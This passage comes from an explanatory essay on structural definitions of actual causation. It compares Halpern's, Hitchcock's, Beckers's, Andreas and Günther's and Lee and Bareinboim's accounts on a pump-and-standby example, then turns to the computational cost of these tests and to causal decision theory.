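4. The equation Y = H or K gives Y = 0, so AC2 holds.
5. A is a single variable, and changing nothing at all leaves the tank full, so AC3 holds.

The decision is therefore an actual cause of the tank's filling. The main pump's running is one as well, with the same witness.

To show that the standby's readiness is not a cause, we have to rule out every possible witness. If we set R to 0 and hold any combination of A, H and K at its actual value, the main pump keeps running, because either the controller still starts it or we have fixed it as running. The tank still fills, so no witness exists. R = 1 cannot be part of a larger cause either. Any set of changes that leaves the tank empty must stop the main pump by changing either A or H, and each of those meets AC2 alone, so AC3 excludes any set that adds R.

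The test works only if the model includes K or a similar variable. If the model has only the equation Y = A or R, A = 1 is no longer a cause by itself. Halpern makes the same point about the two rocks, where the model needs a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle.

### What earlier versions allowed

Halpern's 2015 definition is the third version of one that Halpern and Pearl published in 2001 and updated in 2005. All three versions have the same AC1 and AC3 but differ in AC2.

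The original definition allowed the test to set the witness to values it did not actually have. To show that the controller's decision was a cause, one could suppose that the standby was out of order (R = 0). The tank then fills if the controller starts the main pump and stays empty otherwise.

With that much freedom, the same argument seems to work for the standby. If we suppose that the controller left the main pump off, the tank fills if the standby is ready and stays empty if it isn't. The original definition therefore also included a test of sufficiency. The outcome had to occur with the candidate cause at its actual value and the witness at its supposed values, even if any of the remaining variables were returned to their actual values. The standby's readiness fails this test because, with R = 1 and A = 0, returning K to its actual value of 0 leaves neither pump running and the tank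 empty. The decision passes because, with A = 1 and R = 0, the main pump fills the tank even if other variables are returned to their actual values.

Mark Hopkins and Judea Pearl found a case that this version got wrong. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own gun. The first man loads the gun but the second does not fire it. The third man loads and fires his own, and the prisoner dies. Loading the unfired gun did not cause the death, but the original definition counted it as a cause. This is because, if the second man had fired and the third had not, the death would have depended on the loading, and the loading would have been sufficient for it.

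The update strengthened the sufficiency test by requiring the outcome to occur even if only some of the witness variables take their supposed values and the rest keep their actual ones. In the prisoner's case, if we suppose only that the third man did not fire, the prisoner lives, because the second man did not fire either. The loading therefore fails the test.

The update dealt with the unfired gun, but it still allowed witnesses to take values they never had, and philosophers soon produced other counterexamples. In one by Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and lights if at least two are in the same position. The first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1. The lamp is on because the second and third switches match, and the first seems to have nothing to do with it. But if the second switch had been at 1, the lamp would have been on with the first switch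 at 1 and off with it at 0. The updated definition therefore counted the first switch's position as a cause.

Jonathan Livengood found a similar problem with voting. If one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2, the updated definition counts the 17 votes as causes of the victory but not the 2. If a third candidate is added, for whom nobody votes, the definition also counts the 2 votes for the loser as causes of the winner's victory. Suppose eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, making the score 9–2–8. If one of the loser's supporters had also switched to the third candidate, the top two would have tied at nine.

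The 2015 definition excludes both results because witnesses must keep their actual values. With the second and third switches both at −1, moving the first cannot turn the lamp off. This restriction also makes the sufficiency test unnecessary. If the candidate cause and the witnesses have their actual values, every other variable does too, so the outcome occurs. Halpern proves that the new definition is stricter, since any cause or part of a cause under it is also a cause under both earlier versions.

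The definition is also easier to compute. Deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed witness quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every large model. Under the original definition, even checking a proposed contingency was hard, because the outcome had to hold no matter which of the other variables were returned to their actual values.

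### When both pumps run

In the miswired system (K = R), holding the standby at its actual value keeps it running, so the controller's decision is not a cause by itself. By the same reasoning, the standby's readiness is not a cause by itself either. Setting both A and R to 0 leaves the tank empty, but setting only one of them to 0 does not. A = 1 and R = 1 together meet all three conditions, so they form a joint cause, and each is part of it.

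The original and updated definitions count each pump as a cause, because they let us suppose that the other was off. Under Hitchcock's active-route test, neither is a cause, so he also offers a weaker test. It lets us change variables off the route, provided the rest of the route and the outcome stay as they were. We may therefore switch off the miswired standby, since the main pump keeps running and the tank stays full, and the decision then makes a difference to the outcome. In tonight's correctly wired system, the standby's readiness is still not a cause under the weaker test. To make it matter, we would have to stop the main pump, which would start the standby and so change the route from its readiness to the full tank. Hitchcock admits that the weaker test is less intuitive and less well motivated than his first test.

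Halpern sees an advantage in treating the two acts as a joint cause, because it separates outcomes that needed both acts from outcomes that needed only one. In his example, the fish in a river die after one company dumps 100 kilograms of waste and another dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause, because the fish would have lived if either had dumped nothing. If it takes 50, either company's waste alone would have been enough, and the two are a joint cause. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause. The older definitions treat this last case more strangely, because whether the smaller polluter counts as a cause depends on whether the larger one *could* have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms, even though it dumped 100.

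But people usually ask about one act at a time, and "part of a cause" can sound evasive when the controller's pump supplied half the water. In *Productive Actual Causation*, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) treat the need to combine the two acts as a limitation of the 2015 definition. Halpern replies that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his sense. If so, the disagreement is mostly about words, and the controller is a cause in the everyday sense.

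Another of Halpern's examples shows a problem with this reply. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote, and the man survives. Either the antidote or the absence of poison was enough for him to survive, just as either miswired pump is enough to fill the tank. The two are therefore a joint cause of his survival. If every part of a joint cause is a cause in the everyday sense, the antidote caused his survival. Yet most people would say that it did not save him, since there was no poison to neutralise. Halpern does not find it unreasonable to call the antidote part of a cause, though he accepts that intuitions may differ and suggests that considering what is normal could help.

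The joint verdict is therefore acceptable as a description of dependence, because whether the tank was full depended on the two acts together and on neither alone. It does not cover the fact that each pump delivered water. For that we need Hall's notion of production, which applies to both pumps but not to the antidote.

### A contingency that would not have arisen

The finding that tonight's decision was a cause depends on a situation that the wiring rules out, in which the standby is ready but neither pump runs. A reader may reasonably ask why that situation is relevant to what happened.

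Supposing that neither pump runs is a way to isolate what the decision did through the main pump, not a prediction of what would have happened without it. The test depends on the equation for the tank, Y = H or K, under which the tank stays empty if neither pump runs. That is true of the tank tonight, and an engineer could check it by disconnecting the standby's motor and leaving the main pump off. Every intervention overrides part of the model, including the one in the but-for test, where do(A = 0) ignores whatever led the controller to start the pump.

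The objector can reply that do(A = 0) overrides one variable and then lets the system run, which is what people normally mean by "what would have happened". This is fair, and it is why holding K at 0 cannot show that the decision affected whether the tank filled. The total effect is still zero, and the test is only evidence about how the tank filled.

Some contingencies seem too strange to count. In one of Hitchcock's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder did not save his life, and in a simple model the test gives that result, because he would also have survived if the boulder had not fallen. But we can add a variable for whether the boulder is one metre from his head, when it is too late to duck. Since the boulder was in fact there, we may hold that fixed while supposing that it never fell. The hiker then sees nothing coming, does not duck,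 and is killed by the boulder. In this model, the boulder's fall therefore has an active route to his survival.

Hitchcock leaves the extra variable out because nobody takes seriously the possibility that a boulder could appear in front of the hiker without having fallen. A standby pump that is ready but fails to start is a much more ordinary possibility, and people install alarms for that fault. This standard therefore allows the pump contingency but not the boulder contingency. The standard isn't part of the equations, which can be used to work out what would follow if both pumps were idle, so someone has to judge whether that possibility is worth considering.

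Hall raises a different difficulty, about what it means to hold a variable fixed. In the usual model of the two rocks, Suzy's throw counts as a cause because the bottle would not have shattered without it if we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. But Billy's rock missed because the bottle was already shattered. If Suzy had not thrown, his rock would have been about to strike an intact bottle. We could prevent the hit by removing his rock, but the rock was actually there. We could instead suppose that the bottle was already in pieces, but then the outcome has not changed. Hall argues that the standard equations look right only because "Billy's rock does not hit" shifts between these meanings.

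Hall's objection applies less to the pump model. K = 0 means that the standby's motor is at rest. This is the same definite state whether the standby was never called on or failed to start when called on, and either way it supplies no water. Holding K at 0 keeps the standby as it was, with no need to move it or to fill the tank some other way. The objection therefore weakens the claim that structural models have solved every case of late preemption, but the result for the pumps still holds.

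Defenders of these tests do not claim to have proved them right. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the correct one, and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, suspects that people's judgements of actual causation rest on several conflicting considerations rather than a single coherent concept. If he is right, one reason to call the controller's decision a cause is that the tank's filling depends on it when the standby stays off. Someone who hesitates because the tank would have filled anyway is responding to a different consideration.

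## Where do the structural definitions disagree, and can a better model settle it?

Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the controller's decision is a cause of the tank being full. The same reasoning makes Filipa's flip a cause of the room being bright, although most people feel that her flip only determined which bulb lit.

| | Controller | Filipa |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The main pump ran, the standby stayed off, the tank filled | The right bulb lit, the left stayed dark, the room was bright |
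| Hold fixed | Standby off (K = 0) | Left bulb dark |
| Change | A = 0 | F = 0 |
| Consequence | Neither pump runs | Neither bulb lights |
| Outcome | Empty tank | Dark room |

In both columns, the test keeps the unused route in its unused state and then reverses the act. The definition doesn't require checking whether the opposite act would have produced the same outcome by its own route. Hitchcock's active-route test gives the same two verdicts because it also holds the other route at its actual values.

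A defender of the definition could reply that the lamp is a poor example. Beckers points out in *What Does It Take To Make A Difference?* that philosophers disagree about whether such a bare model represents real switches. The model's equations guarantee that one of the two bulbs lights when the power is on, whereas real bulbs burn out. But adding each bulb's condition to the model creates a harder problem.

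### Two stories with the same equations

S and T stand for whether the right and left bulbs are in working order, and we assume the power is always on. For the pumps, we use the version in which the standby checks only once and locks itself off if the controller has started the main pump. M stands for whether the main pump is in working order.

| Lamp | Pumps |
|---|---|
| Right bulb = F and S | H = A and M |
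| Left bulb = T and not F | K = R and not A |
| Bright = right bulb or left bulb | Y = H or K |

Filipa's case and the controller's have matching equations, and matching values if both bulbs and both pumps work. A definition that uses only equations and values must therefore give the same verdict on both. But the controller's case is early preemption, where nearly everyone finds a cause, and Filipa's is a switch, where most people don't.

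Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism. In their example, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, the neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been different or if the neighbour had watered them, so the equations treat the two factors alike. Some philosophers still count the weather as a cause and not the neighbour's neglect. Others count both, and this disagreement is a second problem because no single verdict can agree with everyone.

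The bodyguard's antidote shows how far a better model can help. In the simple model, the antidote was part of a joint cause of the man's survival, even though the assassin had used no poison. Let Q mean that the assassin holds back, B that the bodyguard gives the antidote, and N that the antidote neutralises some poison. Then N = B and not Q, and the man survives if Q or N. Tonight's pumps have the same equations, with the main pump in place of the assassin's restraint and the standby's readiness in place of the antidote.

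The richer model gives a better answer about the antidote, which, like the standby's readiness, is not a cause. However, it makes the assassin's restraint a cause of the man's survival, by the same derivation that made the controller a cause: with N held at 0, adding the poison kills the man. Few people would give an assassin who stayed at home the credit they give the controller, so two cases with the same equations still attract different judgements.

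### Adding what is normal

As a remedy, Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are. They let a witness count only if the world it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. They also grade causes by their most normal witnesses, so one event can be more of a cause than another. "Normal" can mean statistically typical or in keeping with a rule or a proper function.

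Poisoning is abnormal in most of these senses. The world that would make the assassin's restraint a cause contains a poisoning, so it is less normal than the actual world, and the restraint no longer counts as a cause. Two people can agree on every equation about the flowers and still disagree about whether the neighbour is a cause, because only one of them thinks neighbours ought to water each other's plants.

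But the rule can also remove the controller's decision from the causes. In the world used to test tonight's decision, the standby is ready and the main pump is off, but the standby fails to start. This fault may be ordinary enough to take seriously, but the rule requires the test world to be at least as normal as a night on which everything worked. Halpern and Hitchcock build on the 2005 definition, which would also allow a test world where the standby is out of order, but that is abnormal too on a well-maintained site. Filipa's test world contains a similar fault, a sound bulb that stays dark with the power on. Normality therefore gives us a reason to treat her differently from the controller only if we rank a pump's failure as more normal than a bulb's, and then the difference depends entirely on that ranking.

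A more general objection is that normality brings in facts from outside the causal structure. Lee and Bareinboim treat normality as an optional layer, because including it in the definition makes it hard to tell whether a verdict comes from the equations or from the ranking. The strength of this objection depends on what the definition is for. Experiments show that people's causal judgements shift with what they consider normal, so a theory of those judgements needs something like the ranking. An inspector who wants to know what filled the tank doesn't need one, because it would be strange for the answer to depend on how often the standby broke down last year.

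### Requiring the opposite act to fail

Other definitions are meant to reject switches by structure alone. Several start from an idea that the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for questions of liability. He counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). This means that some set of conditions that actually held was enough for the outcome, and would not have been enough without this one. In structural models, a NESS cause can also work through a chain of such steps. Starting the main pump was enough for it to run, and its running was enough to fill the tank, so the decision is a NESS cause of the full tank. Filipa's flip is a NESS cause of the bright room in the same way.

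Beckers and Vennekens add an asymmetry requirement. An act causes an outcome if it is a NESS cause of it and some alternative to the act would not have been one. This excludes Filipa's act, because flipping the switch to the left would have lit the room through the left bulb. Unfortunately, it also excludes the controller's, because leaving the main pump off would have started the standby, which would have filled the tank. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) accepts that the definition mishandles early and late preemption unless one also considers timing or probability.

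Under his replacement, the counterfactual NESS definition, an act is disqualified only if the alternative would have produced the outcome along the same path or part of it. The controller is a cause again, because leaving the main pump off would have filled the tank along a different path, through the standby. But Filipa also becomes a cause again, because flipping the switch to the left would have lit the room through the left bulb, which is likewise a different path.

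In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) distrusts intuitions about examples and instead bases his definition on how people use causal claims to communicate and learn a model. An event is a cause if the outcome depends on it in some structural simplification of the model. The reasoning is new, but he reports almost the same verdicts as under his earlier definition, and Lee and Bareinboim prove that switches are still causes. In the lamp's case, we may delete the arrow from the left bulb to the room. In the simplified model, the room may or may not be bright when the right bulb is dark, so it *might* have been dark if Filipa had flipped the switch to the left. That possibility is enough for the definition to count her flip as a cause.

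### Starting from an incomplete record

In the 2021 version of their definition, Holger Andreas and Mario Günther keep the model's equations but remove enough facts about what happened that the model no longer determines whether the candidate cause or the effect occurred. If, in this uninformative model, supposing that the candidate cause did not occur implies that the effect did not occur either, then the candidate caused the effect.

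For the pumps, we can erase everything except the fact that the standby did not run. The equations then leave open whether the controller started the main pump and whether the tank filled. If we add that the controller did not start the main pump, it follows that neither pump ran and the tank is empty, so the decision is a cause. For the two-bulb lamp with the power always on, the equations guarantee that the room is bright however much we erase, so Filipa is not a cause.

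Beckers found that the same reasoning also yields false causal claims. In the erased pump model, suppose again that the controller did not start the main pump. The standby did not run either. By its equation, it would have run if it had been ready, so it was not ready. By the 2021 definition, the controller's decision therefore caused the standby to be ready, although no arrow leads from one to the other. In Beckers's own example, Suzy's throw causes Billy's. The mistake is backtracking, which standard interventions prevent by cutting a variable off from its causes.

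Andreas and Günther's 2025 definition also starts from an incomplete record, but adds the cause and checks whether the effect follows. We may erase a fact that is neither upstream nor downstream of the candidate cause only if it is deviant, meaning that it departs from some default. For tonight's pumps, we have to erase the standby's readiness, because if the standby was ready but did not run, we could infer that the main pump was running. The decision is therefore a cause only if being ready departs from the default for a standby pump.

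In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) presents this as a dilemma for Andreas and Günther. In several earlier papers, they separated switches from early preemption by structure alone and criticised other accounts for failing to do so. If they keep to that view, their recent definitions give the wrong verdict on several versions of the switch. If they rely on deviance instead, they can no longer make that criticism, and they get preemption wrong whenever the backup is normal. The second problem is serious for the pumps because the standby is maintained so that it is ready, and better maintenance would therefore weaken the case that the controller filled the tank.

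Beckers also proves that the 2025 definition agrees in every model with one of the pair's regularity definitions, which are based on sets of conditions that are minimally sufficient by law. He proves the same agreement with a counterfactual definition of his own. The good verdicts of the 2025 definition are therefore no reason to abandon counterfactuals, since a counterfactual definition gives the same verdicts. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther (2025) argue that another of their analyses fits our causal judgements better than counterfactual accounts do, and Beckers's proof doesn't settle that comparison.

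### Productive actual causation

In May 2026, Lee and Bareinboim proposed a definition intended to accept preempting causes and reject switches without any appeal to normality. They call it productive actual causation. To test whether X = x caused an outcome, we choose another value x′ and a witness. The witness may take values it did not actually have, but it may include only variables that would have stayed as they were if X had been x′. There are three conditions:

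- **C1, dependence:** Setting X to x′ and the witness to its chosen values changes the outcome, and no smaller part of this combined change could do so.
- **C2, production:** Some path leads from X to the outcome on which every variable in between changes value in the test and is itself a cause of the outcome.
- **C3, asymmetry:** In the model where X is set to x′, that value does not itself meet C1 and C2 for the same outcome.

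As printed, C2 requires the variables in between to pass with the same witness as X, but the paper's worked examples and algorithm allow each variable its own witness.

For the controller's decision, the test goes as follows:

1. Setting A to 0 would change both H and K, so neither can be a witness. This excludes K, the witness in Halpern's test, and leaves only R.
2. Set A and R to 0. The tank is empty, whereas it would be full if only one of them were 0. C1 holds.
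3. On the path A → H → Y, the main pump goes from running to not running. Its running is itself a cause, because without it the tank is empty when the standby is out of order. C2 holds.
4. Now start from a night when the controller leaves the main pump off and the standby fills the tank. Starting the main pump instead would also fill it, whatever the state of the standby. The full tank cannot be made to depend on leaving the main pump off, so C3 holds.

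The decision is a cause. The standby's readiness passes C1 if we suppose the main pump was stopped, but it fails C2 because its only path to the tank runs through K, and K is 0 in the test, as it actually was.

Filipa's flip fails at C1. Flipping the switch to the left would change both bulbs, so only the power can be a witness. Turning off the power darkens the room on its own, so the flip adds nothing to the change. Her case differs from the controller's because a broken standby would not have left the tank empty on its own.

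If the model also includes whether each bulb works, Filipa's flip passes C1, because the room would be dark if she had flipped the switch to the left and the left bulb had burnt out. But C3 now excludes her flip, because flipping the switch to the left would have passed C1 by the same argument, with the right bulb burnt out instead.

The controller whose standby locks itself off has the same equations once we include the main pump's condition, so it is also judged not to be a cause. Lee and Bareinboim accept that a backup which withdraws when it detects the main act has the structure of a switch. They suggest borrowing a legal doctrine under which a voluntary act breaks a causal chain, so that a person's decision to withdraw can be held fixed. That may help with Billy and Suzy, but it doesn't cover an automatic lock, which involves no voluntary act.

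The definition still credits tonight's controller when the main pump's condition is added to the model, because the standby responds to whether the main pump is running, not to the decision. If the controller starts a broken main pump, the standby fills the tank, so the two acts are not symmetric in the way Filipa's are. It is odd, though, that the definition credits the controller with the more thorough backup and not the one whose decision committed the tank to a single pump.

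### Leaving the pumps out of the model

Lee and Bareinboim conclude that telling preemption from switching is "a modeling question, not a definitional one". They argue that the two are the same without intermediate variables. If we leave out H and K, the tank fills if A, or if R and not A. Given that the standby is ready, this becomes "A or not A", which is always true, just as the room is bright whichever way the switch points. Any definition that rejects switches as causes would then have to reject the controller too.

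But this argument fixes the standby's readiness at 1. If R remains a variable, "A, or R and not A" simplifies to Y = A or R, which is false when both are 0. That is the equation for symmetric overdetermination, and under Lee and Bareinboim's own definition, both A and R are causes in that case. In the lamp case without the bulbs, however, the room is bright if P and F, or if P and not F. This simplifies to P, so the switch drops out of the equation. The two cases therefore remain distinct without the pumps and bulbs, provided the model allows for the standby not being ready and the power being off.

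The table gives the verdicts, worked out by hand. The third column covers the miswired pumps, both of which run, and the last covers the model with only A, R and Y.

| Definition | Controller, tonight | Filipa | Controller, both pumps running | Controller, Y = A or R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | No | No | No |
| Halpern (2015) | Yes | Yes | Jointly with R | Jointly with R |
| Beckers and Vennekens | No | No | Yes | Yes |
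| Counterfactual NESS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Andreas and Günther's 2025 definition | If a ready standby is deviant | No | If a ready, running standby is deviant | If a ready standby is deviant |
| Productive actual causation | If R is endogenous | No | Yes | If R is endogenous |

In the last column, A and R play identical roles, so no definition based on the equations can count the controller as a cause without also counting the standby's readiness as one. To that extent, Lee and Bareinboim are right that the model has to include which pump ran. The choice of variables can also reverse verdicts strangely. For example, Beckers and Vennekens deny that the controller is a cause when the model includes the pumps but accept that it is when the pumps are left out, even though leaving them out only removes information.

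Under productive actual causation, the verdict on the controller depends on whether R is endogenous, as the condition in its row shows, because only endogenous variables can be witnesses. If R gets its value from outside the model, as it did when the pumps were introduced, the controller has no witness and fails C1, even with H and K included. Giving R an equation that copies its value from another variable makes the controller a cause again. Halpern's definition also requires R or A to have such an equation before it can be a cause, but its witness for the controller is K, which is already endogenous. It is hard to believe that the controller's part in filling the tank depends on where one draws the boundary of the model.

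Halpern proved that under his approach, adding variables can make a verdict alternate endlessly between "cause" and "not a cause", even if each addition leaves the earlier counterfactuals unchanged. Lee and Bareinboim show that their definition avoids this alternation, since the verdict in Halpern's construction settles at "not a cause". They leave open whether such additions always preserve verdicts. The pump example shows that they don't, and that the change can be an improvement. The standby's readiness is a cause when Y = A or R, but it stops being one once we add H and K, although every counterfactual about A, R and Y stays the same.

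A modeler can also add the missing detail to the outcome. In another of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, Alice and Bob each send a file to a server, and Alice's arrives first. If the server keeps only the first file, Alice's request is a but-for cause of the server holding her file, and Bob's is not. If later files overwrite earlier ones, Bob's request is the but-for cause of the server holding his file, and Alice's is not. If the server keeps both files, both requests are causes. But if the outcome variable represents only whether some file arrived, all three arrangements are the same case of overdetermination.

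Recording which pump filled the tank would likewise make the controller a but-for cause of the tank's being filled by the main pump. Similarly, Filipa causes the room to be lit from the right. Nobody disputes either claim, but neither settles whether the controller caused the tank to be *full*. Using more specific outcomes avoids the disagreement by replacing that question with an easier one.

### The cost of running the tests

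In a model with five variables, one can check every witness by hand. Larger models are a problem for all these definitions because the number of possible witnesses grows exponentially. If each of 20 variables may or may not be held fixed, there are more than a million combinations, without counting other values.

Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm saves work by storing intermediate verdicts and ignoring variables that cannot affect the path it is testing. Its running time grows with the square of the number of variables if the number of direct causes per variable and the length of paths are both capped. The constant factor can be enormous, because the bound on how many variables can influence an outcome grows exponentially with path length. Without those caps, Lee and Bareinboim prove only that the test needs a manageable amount of memory, so it could still take exponentially long.

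Their experiments are more informative about current practice. The experiments used random models with two-valued variables, 50 for each setting, with a ten-second limit on each test. With at most three direct causes per variable, the algorithm's median time at 20 variables was under a second. Their implementations of Halpern's definition, Beckers and Vennekens's, and counterfactual NESS ran out of time beyond about 12 variables. The algorithm's advantage was smaller when variables had more direct causes. A 20-variable model is still much smaller than most models that people fit to data.

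In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (September 2026), Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues replaced the search for a witness with random sampling. They draw many sets of variables to hold fixed and average how much changing the candidate cause affects the outcome across them. The result, which they call probabilistic causal impact, is a score instead of a yes or no.

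In Urbaniak and colleagues' main example, a bank rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Neither her sex nor her credit passes the but-for test, because the bank would also have rejected a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit. If we hold fixed that she never failed a credit check, changing her sex changes the outcome, and their causal score ranks her sex above her credit. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. On a synthetic model that included preemption and overdetermination, the scores matched the expected verdicts in all ten checks. Within 60 minutes on inexpensive hardware, the method handled models well beyond the size at which exact enumeration became infeasible. They also applied it to a deployed property-valuation model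 trained on millions of data points.

The method needs a fitted causal model that can simulate counterfactuals. The analyst must also choose the probability of drawing each set of variables, which affects the score much as a normality ranking affects Halpern and Hitchcock's verdicts. Sampling can miss a rare witness, and Urbaniak and colleagues expect it to take as much computation as enumeration in the worst case.

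Backups can produce that worst case. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each variable in the pump model is held at its actual value. The decision makes a difference only if K is held and H is not, which happens in a quarter of the draws. With 20 standby pumps, all of which would start if the main pump were off, every standby must be held idle and H must still be left free, so the proportion falls to about one draw in two million. In one benchmark, Urbaniak and colleagues could save effort by checking only small witness sets, because any set containing a witness was also a witness. That shortcut fails here because a small set leaves some standby free to fill the tank, and adding H to a successful set keeps the main pump running, so the larger set is not a witness.

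## When choosing, should an agent count an outcome that a backup would secure?

Suppose a full tank is worth 10 to the controller, an empty one is worth nothing, and starting the main pump costs 1. The main pump always works. The controller doesn't know whether the standby is ready but thinks the probability that it is ready is r. Someone else pays for the standby's electricity.

Starting the main pump guarantees a full tank but subtracts 1 from the payoff, so it is worth 9 whatever r is. Leaving it off is worth 10r on average. The controller should therefore start the main pump only if r is below 0.9. For example, it should start the pump if r is 0.8, because leaving it off is worth only 8, but rely on the standby if r is 0.95, when leaving the pump off is worth 9.5.

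The decision's expected effect on the tank, which is 1 − r, leads to the same choices. When r is 0.8, starting the pump raises the chance of a full tank by 0.2, which is worth 2, more than the electricity costs. When r is 0.95, the increase is only 0.05, which is worth 0.5. The controller counts the full tank that the standby would provide, but counts it under both options, so it cancels out of the comparison.

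But if the controller starts the main pump, that decision is an actual cause of the full tank under most of the definitions we have looked at, even if the standby was ready. An act might seem to deserve credit for the good it causes.

### Scoring acts by what they cause

Céspedes, in *Overdetermination in Inuitive Causal Decision Theory*, works out what happens if we give acts that credit. He scores an act by how likely it is to cause each outcome:

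Score of an act = sum over outcomes of P(the act causes the outcome) × V(the act and the outcome)

Here P is the agent's probability, V is the value of the act and outcome together, and "causes" has its ordinary, unanalyzed meaning.

Starting the main pump is certain to cause a full tank, so it scores 9. If the controller leaves it off and the standby fills the tank, it is natural to say that the standby filled it and the controller did nothing. Leaving the pump off therefore scores 0, however reliable the standby is. Under this rule, the controller starts the main pump at every value of r, even at r = 1, where it loses 1 by doing so and the tank would have been full anyway.

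The rule also makes it pointless to find out whether the standby is ready. At r = 0.8, a controller who checks first can leave the main pump off on the eight nights in ten when the standby is ready and start it on the other two. This averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, compared with 9 without checking, so the check is worth up to 0.8. A controller who follows Céspedes's rule gains nothing from checking, because they would start the main pump whatever the result.

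One could reply that leaving the pump off does cause the tank to fill, by letting the standby run. Céspedes finds that this reply makes the rule's advice depend on the kind of backup. If Suzy has to signal to Billy that she won't throw, her signal causes his throw, which breaks the bottle. Both of her options then cause the breaking, so the rule ranks them equally. If Billy throws regardless and his rock would arrive after hers, the rule ranks her options equally only if omissions can be causes. Otherwise, it ranks throwing higher.

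The pump example shows how strange this is. Halpern's 2015 definition allows omissions to be causes, but under tonight's wiring, leaving the main pump off is not a cause of the full tank. If the controller had started the pump, the tank would still be full, whichever variables we held fixed at their actual values. Under the other wiring, where the decision itself locks off the standby, leaving the pump off is a cause. If we hold the main pump at rest, as it was, and suppose that the controller had decided to start it, the standby locks itself off and the tank stays empty. So at r = 1, a controller who uses this definition to score acts would pay for the main pump under tonight's wiring but not under the other, even though each option leads to the same water and the same bill under both.

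Céspedes admits that his rule may give irrational advice. In his example, Suzy has been throwing badly and will probably miss, while Billy will probably hit but won't throw if she does. Under the rule, she should throw, provided that her holding back doesn't count as a cause. The old main pump is a similar case. It fills the tank on 60 per cent of nights, and starting it locks off a standby that would fill the tank on 95 per cent. Starting the main pump is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, and leaving it off is worth 9.5. If leaving it off doesn't count as a cause of the tank being filled, following the rule loses 4.5 in expected value just so that the controller is the one who fills the tank.

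He still sees two reasons for an agent to throw when a backup exists. The first is that two throws make the outcome more secure than one, which is true but already included in the ordinary calculation. Suppose the main pump works on 98 per cent of nights, the standby is ready on 95 per cent, and the two fail independently. The tank fills on 99.9 per cent of nights if the agent starts the main pump with the standby as backup, and on 95 per cent if the agent relies on the standby alone. The extra security is worth 0.49, which is less than the cost of the electricity.

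Céspedes's second reason is that an otherwise indifferent agent may prefer to rely on her own throw rather than on someone else's. This is harmless as a tie-breaker. But he accepts that Suzy should not throw if throwing takes any effort, so this reason never justifies making an effort to secure what a reliable backup would provide.

### Why preemption leaves causal decision theory unharmed

Céspedes's rule seems to fit the name "causal decision theory", since people often summarise that theory as the advice to do whatever tends to cause the best outcomes. The theory's usual formulations, however, rely on counterfactuals. Hitchcock asked in 2013 why preemption, which defeats the simple counterfactual theory of causation, doesn't also defeat a decision theory that relies on counterfactuals.

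Philosophers developed causal decision theory in response to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, you may take either a closed box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that it contains the million, but does not cause the money to be there. Causal decision theorists therefore recommend taking both boxes. Evidential decision theorists rank acts by the evidence they provide for good outcomes, and most of them recommend taking only the closed box.

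Robert Stalnaker proposed the first causal formula in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978:

U(A) = sum over outcomes O of P(if A were done, O would result) × V(O)

If the controller were to start the main pump, the tank would certainly be full and there would be an electricity bill, an outcome worth 9 to the controller. If the controller were to leave the pump off, there would be no bill, and the tank would be full with probability r, which is worth 10, or otherwise empty, which is worth 0.

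Lewis's formula of 1981 uses dependency hypotheses, each of which states how the things the agent cares about depend on what the agent does:

U(A) = sum over dependency hypotheses K of P(K) × V(A and K)

The controller has two to consider:

| | Tank fills either way (probability r) | Tank fills only if the main pump starts (probability 1 − r) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the main pump | 9 | 9 | 9 |
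| Leave it off | 10 | 0 | 10r |

The two formulas agree here because it is settled what would result from each act. They can differ when the result is a matter of chance. In an example from Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, you can pay $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Perhaps it is neither true that you would win if you took the bet nor true that you would lose. Both statements then have probability zero, so Stalnaker's formula values this terrible bet at zero, the same as declining it. Lewis avoids the problem by using statements about what the *chances* would be.

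Neither formula depends on which pump would fill the tank. The first column of the table covers tonight's pumps, the miswired pair that would both run, and any switch whose two settings both lead to a full tank. Definitions of actual causation disagree about these cases, but the disagreement doesn't affect what the controller should do.

This is Hitchcock's answer. As Gallow quotes him, "the relation that figures in formulations of causal decision theory is not actual causation". The relation is Lewis's causal dependence, which Hitchcock regards as a causal relation in its own right. Preemption is a problem for theories of actual causation, but someone deciding whether to pay for a pump needs to know only whether paying would change anything.

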